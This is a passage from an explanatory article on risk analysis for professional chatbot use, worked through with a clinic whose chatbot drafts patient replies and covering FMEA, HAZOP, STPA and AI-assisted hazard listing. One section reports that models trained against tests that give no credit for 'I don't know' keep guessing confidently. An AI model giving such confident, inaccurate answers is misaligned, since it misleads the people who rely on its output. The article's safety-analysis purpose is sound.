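# Risk analysis for using a chatbot in professional work

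## What a risk analysis is and why a chatbot's errors call for one

A risk analysis is an organised way to work out, before anything goes wrong, how an activity could hurt people, how badly and how often, and what would make that less likely. Manufacturers, nuclear regulators and space agencies have long used risk analyses, and British law requires employers to carry out a simpler kind for their workplaces. The same methods suit the newer activity of doing professional work with a chatbot. A chatbot is a product built on a large language model, a program trained on text to write fluent replies to requests. Doctors, lawyers and officials use chatbots to draft letters, summarise files and prepare advice, and the usual safeguard is that a person reads the output before anyone relies on it.

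### Hazard, harm and risk

The Institution of Occupational Safety and Health (IOSH), a professional body, teaches risk assessment using the example of a wet floor. The water is a hazard, a situation that can lead to harm. Harm is the injury, loss or wrong that a person or organisation suffers, in this case a visitor's broken wrist. *Assessing Language Model Deployment with Risk Cards* (Derczynski, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes hazard from harm using the example of a swimming pool. The pool is a hazard every day, and harm occurs when someone who cannot swim gets into deep water.

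Severity is how bad the harm would be if it happened. Likelihood is how often people should expect the harm over a stated period or number of uses. Risk combines severity and likelihood. A control is anything that prevents a hazard, detects it or limits the harm, such as mending a leaking pipe or having a caretaker walk the corridor every hour. Residual risk is the risk left once the controls are in place. In the worked example in IOSH's *Understanding risk assessment*, warning signs already stand by a puddle but the risk is still rated "moderate", so the assessor also asks for the spill to be cleaned up at once and the cleaning procedures to be reviewed.

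A risk of "one in a hundred" means little until someone adds "per year" or "per visitor". In *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a former ExxonMobil risk assessor recommends fixing an interval, typically a year, and giving decision-makers the risk both before and after the controls. The difference between the two figures is the estimated effect of the controls.

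Suppose a clinic's chatbot drafts 1,000 replies to patients a week, and a doctor reviews each one before it goes out. Thirty of the drafts contain an error that matters, and three of those thirty could cause serious harm. One of the three might give a dose ten times too high. The wrong dose in a reply about to go to a patient is the hazard, the poisoning that could follow is the harm, and the doctor's review is the control. A dangerous draft injures a patient only if the doctor misses the error and the patient acts on it. Three such drafts a week is 156 a year. If the doctor caught nine in ten, about 16 would still reach patients, and reviewers' attention tends to weaken when errors are rare.

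### How a language model goes wrong

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses the request and the text it has produced so far to calculate a probability for every possible next token. The software then selects one and repeats the process until the reply is complete. The probabilities come from pretraining, in which the model learns the patterns of a huge body of text, and post-training, in which developers adjust it to be more useful and accurate. Some products also search documents and give the model the results, but the model still generates the reply in the same way.

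Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, explain why this process yields well-written mistakes. They imagine a yes-or-no test in which half the statements are valid text and half are random errors, and they use the model itself as the judge, counting a statement as valid if the model gives it a high enough probability. They then prove that, roughly,

error rate when writing ≥ 2 × error rate when judging.

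The exact version subtracts two correction terms, which are small when wrong answers far outnumber right ones and the model's probabilities are well calibrated. A model seldom misspells words because spelling follows patterns it can learn, whereas birthdays follow no pattern. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, a model that has only been pretrained should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. It could avoid these errors by answering "I don't know", but most of the tests that developers optimise for give no credit for that answer, so models tend to keep guessing after post-training. The researchers asked one leading open model three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

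People judge the clinic's letters by their grammar and assured tone, which the model gets right almost regardless of whether the dose is right. The model's own confidence is not a much better guide. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) found that every model they tested was overconfident about whether it would succeed at a task, although most predicted success better than chance.

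Errors also cluster in places that users find hard to predict. Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, pictures the model's knowledge as a bridge. The pylons are tasks it handles correctly, and the planks between them are guesses, which sag more the longer they are. If the spans alternate between 2 metres and 8 metres, their average length is 5 metres. But someone walking across spends 80% of the distance on the long spans, so the average span underfoot is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. Doubling the number of pylons, which represents a bigger model, shortens every span, but the walker still spends 80% of the distance on the longer ones.

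These numbers come from theory, not measurement, and the gap between 5 and 6.8 arises only because the engineer counts spans instead of metres. A clinic that tested the chatbot on a fair sample of its own messages would avoid that mistake, but it would still have only an average error rate. Its 30 errors in 1,000 replies could be 6 among 900 routine replies and 24 among 100 replies about medication. The error rates would then be under 1% and 24%, and the overall 3% would describe neither group. Counting errors separately for each group would reveal that difference. Users wouldn't think to check for many others because, as Gans notes, a small change in phrasing, length or format can turn a right answer into a wrong one.

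A chatbot can also give different replies to the same request, because it usually selects among the likely tokens partly at random. According to *A pragmatic workflow for integrating large language models into toxicological risk assessment*, a guide for toxicologists, the replies often differ only in wording, but a single token can change the meaning of the rest of a sentence. In *Same Patient, Different Order*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave two models 50 tasks in a simulated patient-record system, such as ordering a test or a drug, and ran each task five times with nothing changed. At an ordinary level of randomness, the larger model placed an order at least once in 43 of the tasks, and in all 43 the orders differed between runs. In 28 of these, the differences involved a dose, a coded value or the substance to be tested for. In 26, the model placed an order on some runs and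 none on others.

The study shows that such divergence happens but gives no general rate, because both models were small enough for a hospital to run on its own machines and the smaller never varied the clinical content of its orders. Stronger models can be more consistent. *Performance of deepseek-R1 and ChatGPT-5.4 thinking* reports that only a few answers changed over three sittings of a laboratory-medicine exam, though an exam question probably leaves less room to vary than a letter does. Users cannot always turn off the randomness. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 rejects the setting once used to reduce it. A good draft in a trial is therefore one of a range of possible drafts, and the clinic can learn that range only by running the same messages repeatedly.

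The range can change when the provider changes the product. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, examined nine companies that sell access to models. All nine offer dated or other versioned names, but only two publish a central list of which version a general name currently refers to, and none gives outsiders a way to confirm that the model the company evaluated is the one it is serving. From May 2024, the provider used the name "deepseek-chat" for several successive versions. Filters, standing instructions and the documents a chatbot searches can also change, and *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) warns that behaviour may then shift with no visible change to the software around the model.

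A chatbot's answers can change over time without improving. *Promise and pitfalls of AI chatbots in complex decision-making for thyroid nodules* tested three chatbots on 12 clinical scenarios in April 2024 and again in March 2025. Gemini changed its answer in seven scenarios, Copilot in five and ChatGPT in four, sometimes towards the guidelines and sometimes away from them. Some of these changes may be due to chance, but either way the 2024 results were a poor guide to how the chatbots answered in 2025.

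### Analysing a use

A risk analysis therefore has to assess a particular use of a model, not just the model itself. Derczynski and colleagues observe that a tendency to state falsehoods may be a high risk when someone wants political information and a low one in creative writing. The risk depends on the task, the people involved and how much they rely on the output. If the clinic's chatbot also wrote the staff newsletter, an invented detail there would mean printing a correction the following week. The same kind of invention in a reply about blood thinners could put someone in hospital, and it is more dangerous for a patient who lives alone than for one whose pharmacist will query the dose. Published test scores are evidence of how often a model errs, but the clinic cannot use them to determine who would be harmed.

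Rob Alexander, a senior lecturer at the University of York who works on systems whose failure can injure or kill, argues in *Managing the risks of genAI through a safety-critical lens* (2026) that society does not yet know how to use generative AI well, or how to avoid using it badly. He thinks little process is needed where a user can easily tell whether the output is good and the risks are low, as when someone uses an ordinary tool to make a picture in place of clip art. For uses such as summarising the results of medical investigations, or deciding who gets credit or housing, he wants people to foresee the likely failures, assess their impact, take steps to prevent or detect them, and then monitor whether those steps work.

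These measures form a wider "system" around the tool, and Alexander expects the work to be more like building custom software than using an off-the-shelf program. For the clinic, the system might include a rule on which messages the chatbot may answer, the patient's record on screen beside the draft, and a running count of errors found. Alexander adds that a use that seemed fine as a prototype may turn out not to be viable.

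The piece argues from experience, without data, but it relies only on the premises that failures are hard to predict and that stakes differ, both of which are hard to dispute. Its weak point is the phrase "easy to know", because fluent errors make output look easier to check than it is. People will therefore tend to put too many uses in the low-effort group.

### The objection that this is too heavy

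Few offices carry out a risk analysis for their word processor, and many people will feel that a chatbot doesn't need one either. A formal analysis can take a lot of work, as it does in English general practice. The health service has two clinical safety standards, DCB0129 for suppliers and DCB0160 for the organisations that deploy their products. A local medical committee, which represents family doctors, explains in *Use and adoption of AI ambient scribes in general practice* that a practice wanting AI to write up its consultations must therefore appoint a trained clinical safety officer, read the supplier's safety documents and complete its own assessment. Grimes and Oskrochi (2025), in *The NHS's digital blind spot*, complain that services outside hospitals repeatedly receive such duties without the resources to carry them out.

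Many organisations skip the work. *Digital Health Technology Compliance*, by Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues, counted 14,747 deployments of digital tools across the NHS organisations that answered its survey. Of these, 17.4% were fully assured and 70.1% had no documented assurance. The burden of the work may not be the only reason, since researchers told BMJ Group's *Due to lack of safety architecture to support envisaged digital transformation* that nobody routinely monitors or enforces compliance.

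The standard reply is that effort should grow with the stakes. *Risk assessment* (2014), a leaflet from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), tells employers that the exercise is not about "huge amounts of paperwork" and that greater hazards need more robust controls. In its guidance to inspectors, HSE asks for more rigour as the initial risk rises. It lets employers rule out a measure only if the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the risk the measure removes, a test that goes back to a 1949 coal-mining case. Everyday hazards rarely need an explicit evaluation, because established good practice already covers them.

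That last allowance is of limited help to chatbot users because it depends on good practice existing, and *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, from the Royal College of General Practitioners (RCGP), is still calling for national guidance. HSE also refuses to consider whether a particular organisation can afford a control. This is hard on small clinics but right for patients, because a tenfold overdose does the same harm whatever the size of the practice. The RCGP proposes that the bodies that commission care give practices access to shared safety experts, which seems sensible. All eleven focus groups in NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* wanted analysis to stay mandatory, but there was also wide support for tiers that match the requirements to the risk.

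The objection holds for the newsletter, where a minute's thought about the worst plausible error is enough analysis, but not for the replies to patients. Alexander says hazard lists and similar documents are valuable for what people learn while making them, which is a good reason not to have the chatbot write them.

### The steps in order

HSE's *Steps needed to manage risk* gives five steps for any workplace: identify the hazards, assess the risks, control them, record the findings, and review the controls. A chatbot needs a slightly longer sequence because its use has to be defined first and the human check should be assessed separately.

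1. Describe the use: the task, the people it affects, the information the chatbot receives, and how far anyone relies on the output.
2. Find the hazards by going through the work and asking how each part of it could go wrong.
3. Rate the severity of the harm each hazard could lead to.
4. Estimate the likelihood of that harm over a stated period or number of uses.
5. Judge what each existing control is worth, human review included, by measuring it where possible.
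6. Remove hazards where that is feasible, for instance by barring the chatbot from questions about doses, and add controls for the rest.
7. Work out the residual risk and decide whether to go ahead, narrow the use or drop it.
8. Monitor the live use, and return to the analysis when the model, the task or the staff change.

From the second step on, the clinic writes its findings in a hazard log, a running record of hazards, ratings, controls and who is responsible for them.

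## Finding the hazards in a piece of work

Many hazards begin outside the chatbot, in what the software leaves out of the request, what the reviewer can see on the screen, or what the reader does with the answer. Teams can miss these hazards because they tend to think first of the chatbot's own mistakes. A map of the work keeps all these places in view, so it should come before any formal method.

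### Mapping the work

The clinic's map begins with the chatbot's input. A patient writes a message, and the software adds parts of the patient's record before passing both to the chatbot. The clinic needs to know exactly which parts. If the software sends the list of current drugs but not the allergies, the drafts will take no account of allergies unless the patient mentions them, however good the model is. The chatbot then drafts a reply in the doctor's name, which the duty doctor checks and can approve, edit or discard. The patient usually acts on the reply, but sometimes it may be a parent, a carer or a pharmacist who reads it on the patient's phone.

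*Emerging Risks and Mitigations for Public Chatbots* (Stanley and Lettie, 2024), a report from the US nonprofit MITRE, divides the path from question to answer into six phases. The software processes the input, tries to match it to a known type of request, generates content and runs automatic checks. A person then reviews the result, and the software presents it to the user. Not every product has all six phases, and marking the ones the clinic's product has may reveal a step nobody had considered. Suppose the software gives a pre-approved answer to requests for repeat prescriptions and sends everything else to the model. A patient who writes "I need more tablets because I've been taking double" could then get the routine answer about where to collect a prescription.

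The map should also cover use outside the tool's purpose, which product safety engineers call foreseeable misuse. Collier, Gruss and Abrahams, in *How good are large language models at product risk assessment?*, trace it to people who misunderstand a product, misread its instructions or make wrong assumptions about its use. People at the clinic could misuse the chatbot in good faith. A receptionist might paste in a caller's question without the caller's record. A doctor who likes the letters might start using the chatbot to interpret test results. A patient might report chest pain at eleven at night through a service meant for routine questions.

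A map drawn from the supplier's brochure will miss much of this. *The Myth of Effortless Clinical Documentation Automation* is a commentary on AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the notes. It attributes their appeal to the assumptions that software can cleanly take over the paperwork and that clinicians' review will control the remaining risk. It argues that studying the whole work system, including the people in it, can challenge both assumptions. For the clinic, this means someone should sit beside the duty doctor for an hour. If the doctor approves drafts between appointments with the record closed, the map should show it.

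### Listing failure modes

In a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a team takes the steps on the map one at a time and lists the ways each could go wrong. For every failure mode, the team writes down its possible causes, its effect and how anyone would detect it. For example, a dose ten times too high in the draft is a failure mode. One possible cause is that the patient typed 5 mg instead of 0.5 mg and the chatbot repeated it. The effect is an overdose. Keeping these separate takes some discipline, but it is useful because a control may act on the cause, the failure mode or the effect. In this example, the software could insert the recorded dose, the doctor could check the draft against the record, or the reply could tell the patient what to do after taking too much.

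Four completed rows for the clinic might look like this.

| Step | Failure mode | Cause | Effect | How anyone would notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The software sends the record to the chatbot | The drug list is out of date | The hospital changed a drug last week and nobody has entered its letter | The reply tells the patient to continue a drug that the hospital stopped | The doctor opens the hospital letter; nothing in the draft looks wrong |
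| The chatbot drafts the reply | The dose is ten times too high | The chatbot repeats the patient's typing error, or generates a plausible number | The patient takes an overdose | The doctor compares the dose with the record, or a pharmacist queries it |
| The doctor reviews the draft | The doctor approves a reply that lacks a warning to seek urgent help | The draft reads well, and an omission leaves nothing on the page to catch the eye | A patient with early signs of bleeding waits at home | Probably nobody, until the patient gets worse or writes again |
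| The patient reads the reply | The patient applies the advice to the wrong medicine | The patient takes two drugs, and the reply says only "your tablet" | The patient stops a drug that they need | The patient asks a follow-up question, or a pharmacist notices an uncollected prescription |

The stale drug list would cause trouble even if the model made no errors. The doctor's comparison with the record is the main way to catch a wrong dose, but that review can also fail, so it has its own row. A team that lists human review only as a means of detection won't ask what could make it fail. Teams often then score each row and multiply the scores into a priority number, but the scoring can't account for a hazard that has no row.

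Bednarczyk, Zaghir and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Patient Safety Risks in Generative AI*, adapted the method to clinical text written by a language model. Eight experts from several disciplines used the literature and brainstorming to draw up a final list of 14 failure modes. Reviewers then independently checked 36 discharge summaries that an open model had written from the real records of four patients at Geneva University Hospitals. They marked the failure modes they found and rated each for severity and ease of detection. Agreement between reviewers improved from the first round to the second, when it was moderate to substantial on which failure modes were present and good on the ratings. The evaluators gave the framework 79.2 out of 100 for usability on an adapted version of a standard questionnaire.

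These results suggest that different people can apply such a list in much the same way, at least after practice. The clinic should therefore have two doctors mark the same batch of drafts and compare the results before it relies on either doctor's marks. Reviewers who agree can still all miss a hazard that is not on the list. The summaries also covered only four patients. If none of them was pregnant, for instance, the summaries could not have shown how the model handles a drug that is dangerous in pregnancy.

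A much shorter list can still be useful. *Development and Clinical Evaluation of a Large Language Model–Based System* evaluated a system that rewrites heart-scan reports for patients. Before testing, it named three failure modes: invented clinical implications, omission of important changes over time, and misread numbers. In one report, the system then wrongly inferred that the patient had received a pacemaker, which is an invented clinical implication. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) is a closer model for the clinic because it provides a taxonomy of errors for AI-drafted replies to patients.

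### Guide words for a text

A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) starts from what a process is meant to do and looks for deviations from it. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) contrasts this with other traditional methods, which look for failures. HAZOP began in chemical plants, where engineers combine a quantity, such as the flow through a pipe, with a fixed set of guide words. For each combination, such as "no flow", "more flow" or "less flow", they ask what could cause the deviation and what would follow.

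A reply to a patient also has an intention, and the team has to write it down first. Suppose a patient on the blood thinner warfarin asks whether ibuprofen is safe for a bad back. A good reply tells the patient not to take it, suggests paracetamol and states the daily limit, and lists the signs of bleeding that need urgent care. The team can then apply five guide words:

- No: the reply leaves out the signs of bleeding.
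- More: the daily limit for paracetamol is too high, or the reply contains so many warnings that the patient never reaches the important one.
- Less: the reply advises the patient to "be careful with" ibuprofen, which is weaker than telling them not to take it.
- Other than: the reply suggests naproxen, a similar painkiller with the same danger.
- Late: the reply arrives the next day, when the patient has already taken three doses.

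"More" and "less" are especially useful for text because they help the team find problems in replies where every sentence is true. A reviewer looking for false statements would have no reason to stop at "Be careful with ibuprofen", for example. "No" prompts the team to look for omissions, which are hard to spot in a draft because the reader has to know what should be there. The words also apply to the chatbot's input. A patient's message can contain less than the chatbot needs, such as when it leaves out a pregnancy.

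The method is repetitive. Applying five words to three intentions produces 15 questions for one type of message, and many of the answers will be dull. The method also depends on someone stating the intention correctly. A team that had forgotten about the signs of bleeding would not notice their absence when applying the word "no".

### Control and feedback

Some accidents happen even though every part works as its designers intended. Leveson and Thomas describe car ferries in Washington state that came to a standstill because rental cars would not start at port. The rental company had fitted an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved with its engine off, as parked cars do on a ferry. Something similar could happen at the clinic. The software copies the patient's record at 9 a.m., and the chatbot drafts a reply from that copy. At noon the laboratory adds a result to the record showing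 that the patient's kidneys are failing. At 2 p.m. the doctor carefully checks the draft against the 9 a.m. copy, which the software displays beside it, and approves a dose that the kidneys can no longer clear.

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is a four-step method for looking for such cases.

The team first names the losses it wants to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. For the clinic, the loss is injury to a patient. One hazard is that a patient receives advice that is unsafe for them, and another is that a patient who needs urgent care does not find out in time.

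The team then draws who controls what. A controller is a person or device that makes decisions to reach a goal. Its decisions and instructions are called control actions, as distinct from controls, which are the safeguards defined earlier. What it learns about the results is called feedback. The practice manager decides which messages the chatbot may answer and how much time doctors have for review. The doctor approves, edits or discards drafts. The patient takes the medicine or stops it. Beside each decision, the team draws the feedback that the controller receives. The drawing will show gaps in the feedback if the manager sees only how many replies went out and the doctor seldom hears what happened to a patient afterwards.

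Missing feedback can change how people act. Leveson and Thomas describe a flight simulator whose pedals kept breaking, although the same pedals lasted in real aircraft. The simulator did not reproduce the slight dip of the nose as a plane comes to a stop, so pilots braked longer and harder than they needed to, and stronger pedals would not have corrected that.

In the third step, the team asks when each control action would be unsafe. It considers four possibilities: not giving the action; giving it; giving it too early, too late or in the wrong order; and stopping it too soon or continuing it too long. The last applies only to actions that go on for a time, such as braking. *Hazard Analysis of Health Information Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA)* (Kim, 2025) leaves it out for one-off actions by hospital computing staff, and the team can leave it out for the doctor's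 approval too.

| The doctor's approval | When it is unsafe |
|---|---|
| Not given | A correct reply stays in the queue although the patient needs to stop a drug today |
| Given | The draft contains a dose ten times too high, or lacks a warning that the patient needs |
| Given too early | A blood test that affects the dose is due back the same afternoon |
| Given too late | The reply tells the patient to skip tonight's dose, which the patient has already taken |

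In their handbook, Leveson and Thomas tell analysts to state who acts, which action is involved, how it is unsafe, in what circumstances, and which hazard follows. The circumstances matter most, because the clinic wants doctors to approve drafts and needs to know when approval does harm. They also forbid analysts to drop an unsafe action just because a safeguard exists, since the safeguard may fail. The clinic therefore has to keep "approves a dose ten times too high" on its list even if a pharmacist would notice.

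The fourth step is to ask why someone would take the unsafe action. Kim analyzes a case in which computing staff fail to update an alert after the code for a drug changes. This can happen without any component breaking. The staff may believe that another team has made the change, or a long approval process may delay it. They may also take the alert's silence as a sign that it is working. Similar problems can arise in the clinic. The doctor may believe that the software has already checked the doses, or two doctors who share a queue may each leave the difficult drafts to the other. If no patient has complained, both may conclude that the drafts are sound.

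In *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems*, Hagiwara, Fitch and Trapp (2026) analysed a system that suggests diagnoses, treating "clinician verifies the diagnosis" as one of five control actions. They found 12 unsafe control actions and 22 scenarios that could lead to them. For example, a clinician might review the output inadequately or disregard the AI's recommendations entirely. They deliberately left out errors in the algorithm and the data, so their list covers only part of what the clinic needs. They have not yet tested the resulting screen design with clinicians, so the study shows that the method can identify specific hazards and produce design rules, but not that the rules protect patients.

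### Choosing among the methods

FMEA is good at finding hazards like the stale drug list, where one step goes wrong and later steps carry the error forward. The completed rows also fit into a hazard log. But a team that goes through the steps one by one has little reason to ask whether two sound steps could combine badly, as with the kidney result. Analyzing control and feedback leads the team to consider such combinations, as well as delays and unclear responsibility. Neither method prompts the team to check how strongly a sentence is worded, but guide words help with that.

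Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison STPA found all the causes that older methods found and many more, at much lower cost. But Leveson invented STPA, and for evidence they point to presentations at STPA workshops. Others describe the method as expensive. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) calculates that a small system with 5 components and 20 control actions can produce 80 unsafe control actions and 320 loss scenarios, counting four unsafe actions for each control action and four scenarios for each unsafe action. Many would be trivial, but someone still has to read them. In radiotherapy, analysts often combine methods. *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy* found 11 studies that used fault trees, which trace a bad outcome back through its possible causes, and nine of them also used FMEA.

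A clinic with only an hour or two should start with the doctor's approval, the last decision before a reply reaches a patient. The team can list the ways this approval could be unsafe, using the guide words to fill in the circumstances, such as the doctor approving a draft that leaves out a warning, states it too weakly, names the wrong drug or comes too late. This covers both the errors in the text and the weaknesses of the check in one sitting. A full FMEA justifies the extra days when the work has many steps and several people handle them, or when the clinic must show a regulator that it has considered every step.

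### What users' complaints add

User complaints show problems that people have actually met, including some that a team using these methods might not imagine. In *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes*, Dai, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied comments that doctors in a large US hospital system typed into one AI scribe between June 2024 and October 2025. The scribe covered 50,123 consultations by 470 doctors, but only 55 of the doctors left written comments, on 467 consultations. The researchers set aside 77 comments unrelated to safety, grouped the remaining 390 with clustering software and examined the groups by hand.

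The largest group, 72 comments or 18.5%, concerned medication. Doctors reported misspelt drug names, wrong doses and too little detail in instructions for tapering a drug. A team with a list of guide words would probably have thought of those. Other problems are harder to foresee without seeing the scribe in use. In 37 comments, doctors complained that it had credited statements to the wrong speaker, mixed up who was at the appointment or recorded wrong past diagnoses. Another 59 concerned discussions that the scribe had left out, including discussions of surgery. The clinic's chatbot doesn't listen to conversations, but it could also confuse people. If a mother writes from her own account about her son's fever, the software may attach her record to the request and the draft may give an adult dose.

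The counts cannot serve as error rates. Doctors sent 72 comments reporting medication errors in 50,123 consultations, or about one in 700, but this excludes errors they corrected without commenting. The other 415 doctors sent no comments. One doctor sent 151, and a group of 67 about sleep medicine seems to reflect a single specialist. The size of a group therefore depends heavily on which doctors choose to comment.

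The researchers also analysed survey answers from 279 doctors, most of whom used other companies' scribes. Some reported that the scribe had invented diagnoses, examination findings and medication recommendations. Others said it prevented mistakes they used to make when typing while listening. A hazard analysis should also record the mistakes a chatbot prevents, because the clinic is choosing between the chatbot's drafts and replies that tired doctors type themselves.

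Dai and colleagues suggest guiding users to comment on safety. The clinic could use a short box beside the "approve" button to ask what was wrong with the draft and whether it could have hurt someone.

Incidents at other organisations can also reveal hazards that a team has missed. Stanley and Lettie searched a public database of AI incidents and found 52 in which a chatbot's output had caused harm or could have done so. They sorted the problems into ten categories, including false information, bad advice and leaks of confidential data. A medical team could easily overlook another of the categories, promises or commitments that the organisation never meant to make. If a draft tells a patient "we have booked you in for Thursday", a doctor checking for clinical errors may let it pass, and the patient will wait for an appointment that does not exist.

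### Asking a chatbot for hazards

A chatbot can list hazards in minutes, but early tests of its answers gave mixed results. In *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?*, Diemert and Weber (2023) described three versions of a water heater to ChatGPT and asked 78 questions in the style of STPA, such as whether switching on the heating element too early could make the water dangerously hot. They found something correct and useful in 64% of the answers and something incorrect in 59%. The share of useful answers fell as the heater became more complex, from 5 of 6 for the simplest version to 25 of 44 for the most complex.

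Collier and colleagues had ChatGPT 3.5 assess six consumer products, including hammers, window blinds and bath toys, and asked product safety professionals to judge the results. The professionals thought it was better at brainstorming failure modes and remedies than at the rest of the work. They found its guidance generic and occasionally outlandish. That version is long out of date, and current models would make fewer plain errors about household products.

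In more recent trials, models have supplied a lot of material for the analysis. In *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) applied STPA to a chatbot that recommends hiking trails, using GPT-4o for much of the listing. They identified 20 kinds of people and organisations with a stake in the chatbot, 145 losses and 1,159 hazards. Generating the hazards took a few minutes and cost less than two dollars. The model then helped to merge the hazards into 50, while the researchers supervised how finely to divide them. The researchers say they would not otherwise have expected some of these hazards, such as recommending a trail in dangerous conditions. This is a single illustration, and they did not check the 50 hazards against a list made by experienced analysts.

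In *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, Nair, Court and colleagues (2026) asked four language models what experts might have missed when analysing a web-based tool that plans radiotherapy. Experts had analysed the tool twice, and the later analysis had produced 290 failure modes. The models proposed 190. The team, all of whom had at least three years' experience with the tool, discarded 44 of these as irrelevant or meaningless and 67 as duplicates, which left 79 new ones.

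The experts judged that most of the 79 hazards posed little risk. The three that passed the threshold for high risk all concerned who does the checking. In the most serious, staff skip their own checks because they assume that the software or a colleague has done them. In another, each person leaves the responsibility to someone else without saying so. In the third, nobody has the job of checking the outlines that the software draws on the scan. Two groups of users in South Africa found these risks plausible but had local safeguards against them. An earlier analysis had already listed skipped checks but attributed them to too much trust in the software. The study had no comparison group, so a fresh team of people might have found as many hazards.

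The models were much weaker at judging which risks mattered. Their priority numbers averaged 110 against the experts' 36, and their ranking matched the experts' barely better than chance (0.53, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The experts' numbers are an uncertain standard, since *PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance* (2026) cites a study in which such numbers varied by an order of magnitude. Even so, the clinic should use a chatbot for suggestions and leave the ranking to people who know its patients.

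### The competence shadow

In Nair and colleagues' study, people did their own analysis before anyone consulted a model. In *The Competence Shadow*, Siddique (2026) argues that this order matters more than the quality of the tool. The "competence shadow" is the narrowing of people's thinking after they read an AI's analysis, and the danger is that they no longer think to look for some hazards. Siddique describes four mechanisms.

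The AI's list influences which other hazards people think of. If it divides the clinic's hazards into wrong facts, wrong doses and breaches of privacy, a doctor will readily think of more wrong doses but may never think of a reply that arrives too late. People also give their attention to checking the 40 listed items, where they can see their progress and know when they are done, rather than to searching for missing ones. They doubt hazards they found themselves if the AI did not list them too, and may drop a valid concern. Managers who see a list appear in minutes may also allow less time for the analysis.

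The paper turns these effects into numbers. Suppose there are 100 hazards to find, and that an engineer working alone would find 85 and the AI 65. When the engineer starts from the AI's list, Siddique assumes that framing leaves 80% of the engineer's ability to find the rest, that only 30% of the effort goes into looking for them, that the engineer keeps 70% of findings that the AI lacks, and that 60% of the normal time is available. The expected share found is then

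0.65 + 0.35 × (0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.85) ≈ 0.68.

Of the 35 hazards that the AI missed, the engineer finds about three. Together they find 68, which is 17 fewer than the engineer would have found alone. Siddique does the same calculation for three other ways of dividing the work.

| Way of dividing the work | Predicted share of hazards found |
|---|---|
| The AI analyses first and a person reviews its list | 68% |
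| Three people and the AI analyse separately, then someone merges the results | 88% |
| People do the analysis and the AI only formats and cross-references it | 84% |
| A person analyses first, then the AI looks for gaps | 90% |

The percentages come from a theoretical model and are not findings. Siddique calls the parameters illustrative and says that nobody has measured them in safety work. Some of the differences also come from how the formulas are built. The formula behind the 88% includes an assumed blind spot that all the analysts share, and the other formulas don't. Without it, the 88% would be close to 100%. The 90% assumes that the person who goes first has all the time they need. Under the milder time pressure that Siddique assumes for separate analyses, the same formula would give about 81%, below the unaided engineer's 85%.

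A stronger AI would also change the result. The paper states that starting from the AI's list does no harm once the AI can find 74% of the hazards by itself, but the paper's formula gives about 84%. Some current models may reach that level on familiar kinds of system, but this is hard to check because nobody has a complete list of the hazards in a real clinic.

The advice to analyse first doesn't depend on these numbers. If the shadow is as strong as Siddique supposes, analysing first lets the clinic find many hazards it would otherwise miss. If the shadow is weak, the clinic loses an hour or two and can still get all the AI's suggestions afterwards. Alexander's point about learning from making such lists also applies, since the doctors who help make this one will later check drafts for the same failures. The argument assumes that the clinic protects time for the first analysis, which a manager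 who has seen how fast the chatbot works may be reluctant to do.

Two doctors and a receptionist could use the map to list hazards themselves and save the list with the date. One of them could then give the chatbot only the map, in a new conversation, and ask for hazards, so that the staff's list could not influence its answer. Another request could include the list and ask what is missing. Each run costs very little, so the clinic can do both. Wrong answers can be useful too. Diemert and Weber point out that they may expose something the description left unclear. If the chatbot wrongly assumes that a pharmacist sees every reply, the map may not show who does.

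Using a chatbot for hazard analysis adds hazards. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to an AI system that performs hazard analysis, and finds that the system could fail to log a request, attribute parts of one analysis to different model versions, or send out a report with unresolved errors. The clinic should keep the exact request, the date and the model's name with the answer, and mark in the hazard log which entries came from the chatbot. Siddique observes that an FMEA table people reasoned through can look identical to one they merely accepted from an AI.

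## Rating how severe the consequences would be

The clinic's hazard log may hold fifty entries, from a wrong dose to a misspelt surname, and the staff don't have time to deal with them all at once. Rating severity helps them decide which to take first. Like risk as a whole, severity depends on how the chatbot's output is used, so the clinic can't rate an error without knowing who will read it and what they will do next.

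A draft might tell a patient to take one tablet every day when the record says once a week. If the tablet is folic acid, a vitamin, the mistake is harmless. If it is methotrexate, an arthritis drug that patients take weekly, daily doses can kill. The same sentence does no harm in an exercise where medical students have to find the mistake.

An article on Mondaq, a website that publishes lawyers' commentary, applies this reasoning to customer service. People rely lightly on a public chatbot that looks up office hours, but much more on one inside their own account that greets them by name and gives them a payment deadline. The article also discusses *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which the airline's chatbot told a customer to buy an ordinary ticket and claim the bereavement fare afterwards, although the airline's policy required the request before travel. Air Canada pointed out that the correct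 policy was elsewhere on its website, but a Canadian tribunal still held it liable for negligent misrepresentation. Likewise, the clinic shouldn't give a wrong dose a lower rating because the right one is printed on the packet, unless it has reason to think that patients check.

### The NHS scale

The safety documents for the NHS's *Core Information Standard*, which covers shared patient records, use a five-level severity scale based on the injury and the number of patients affected. In the table, "quick recovery" means recovery that doctors expect in the short term.

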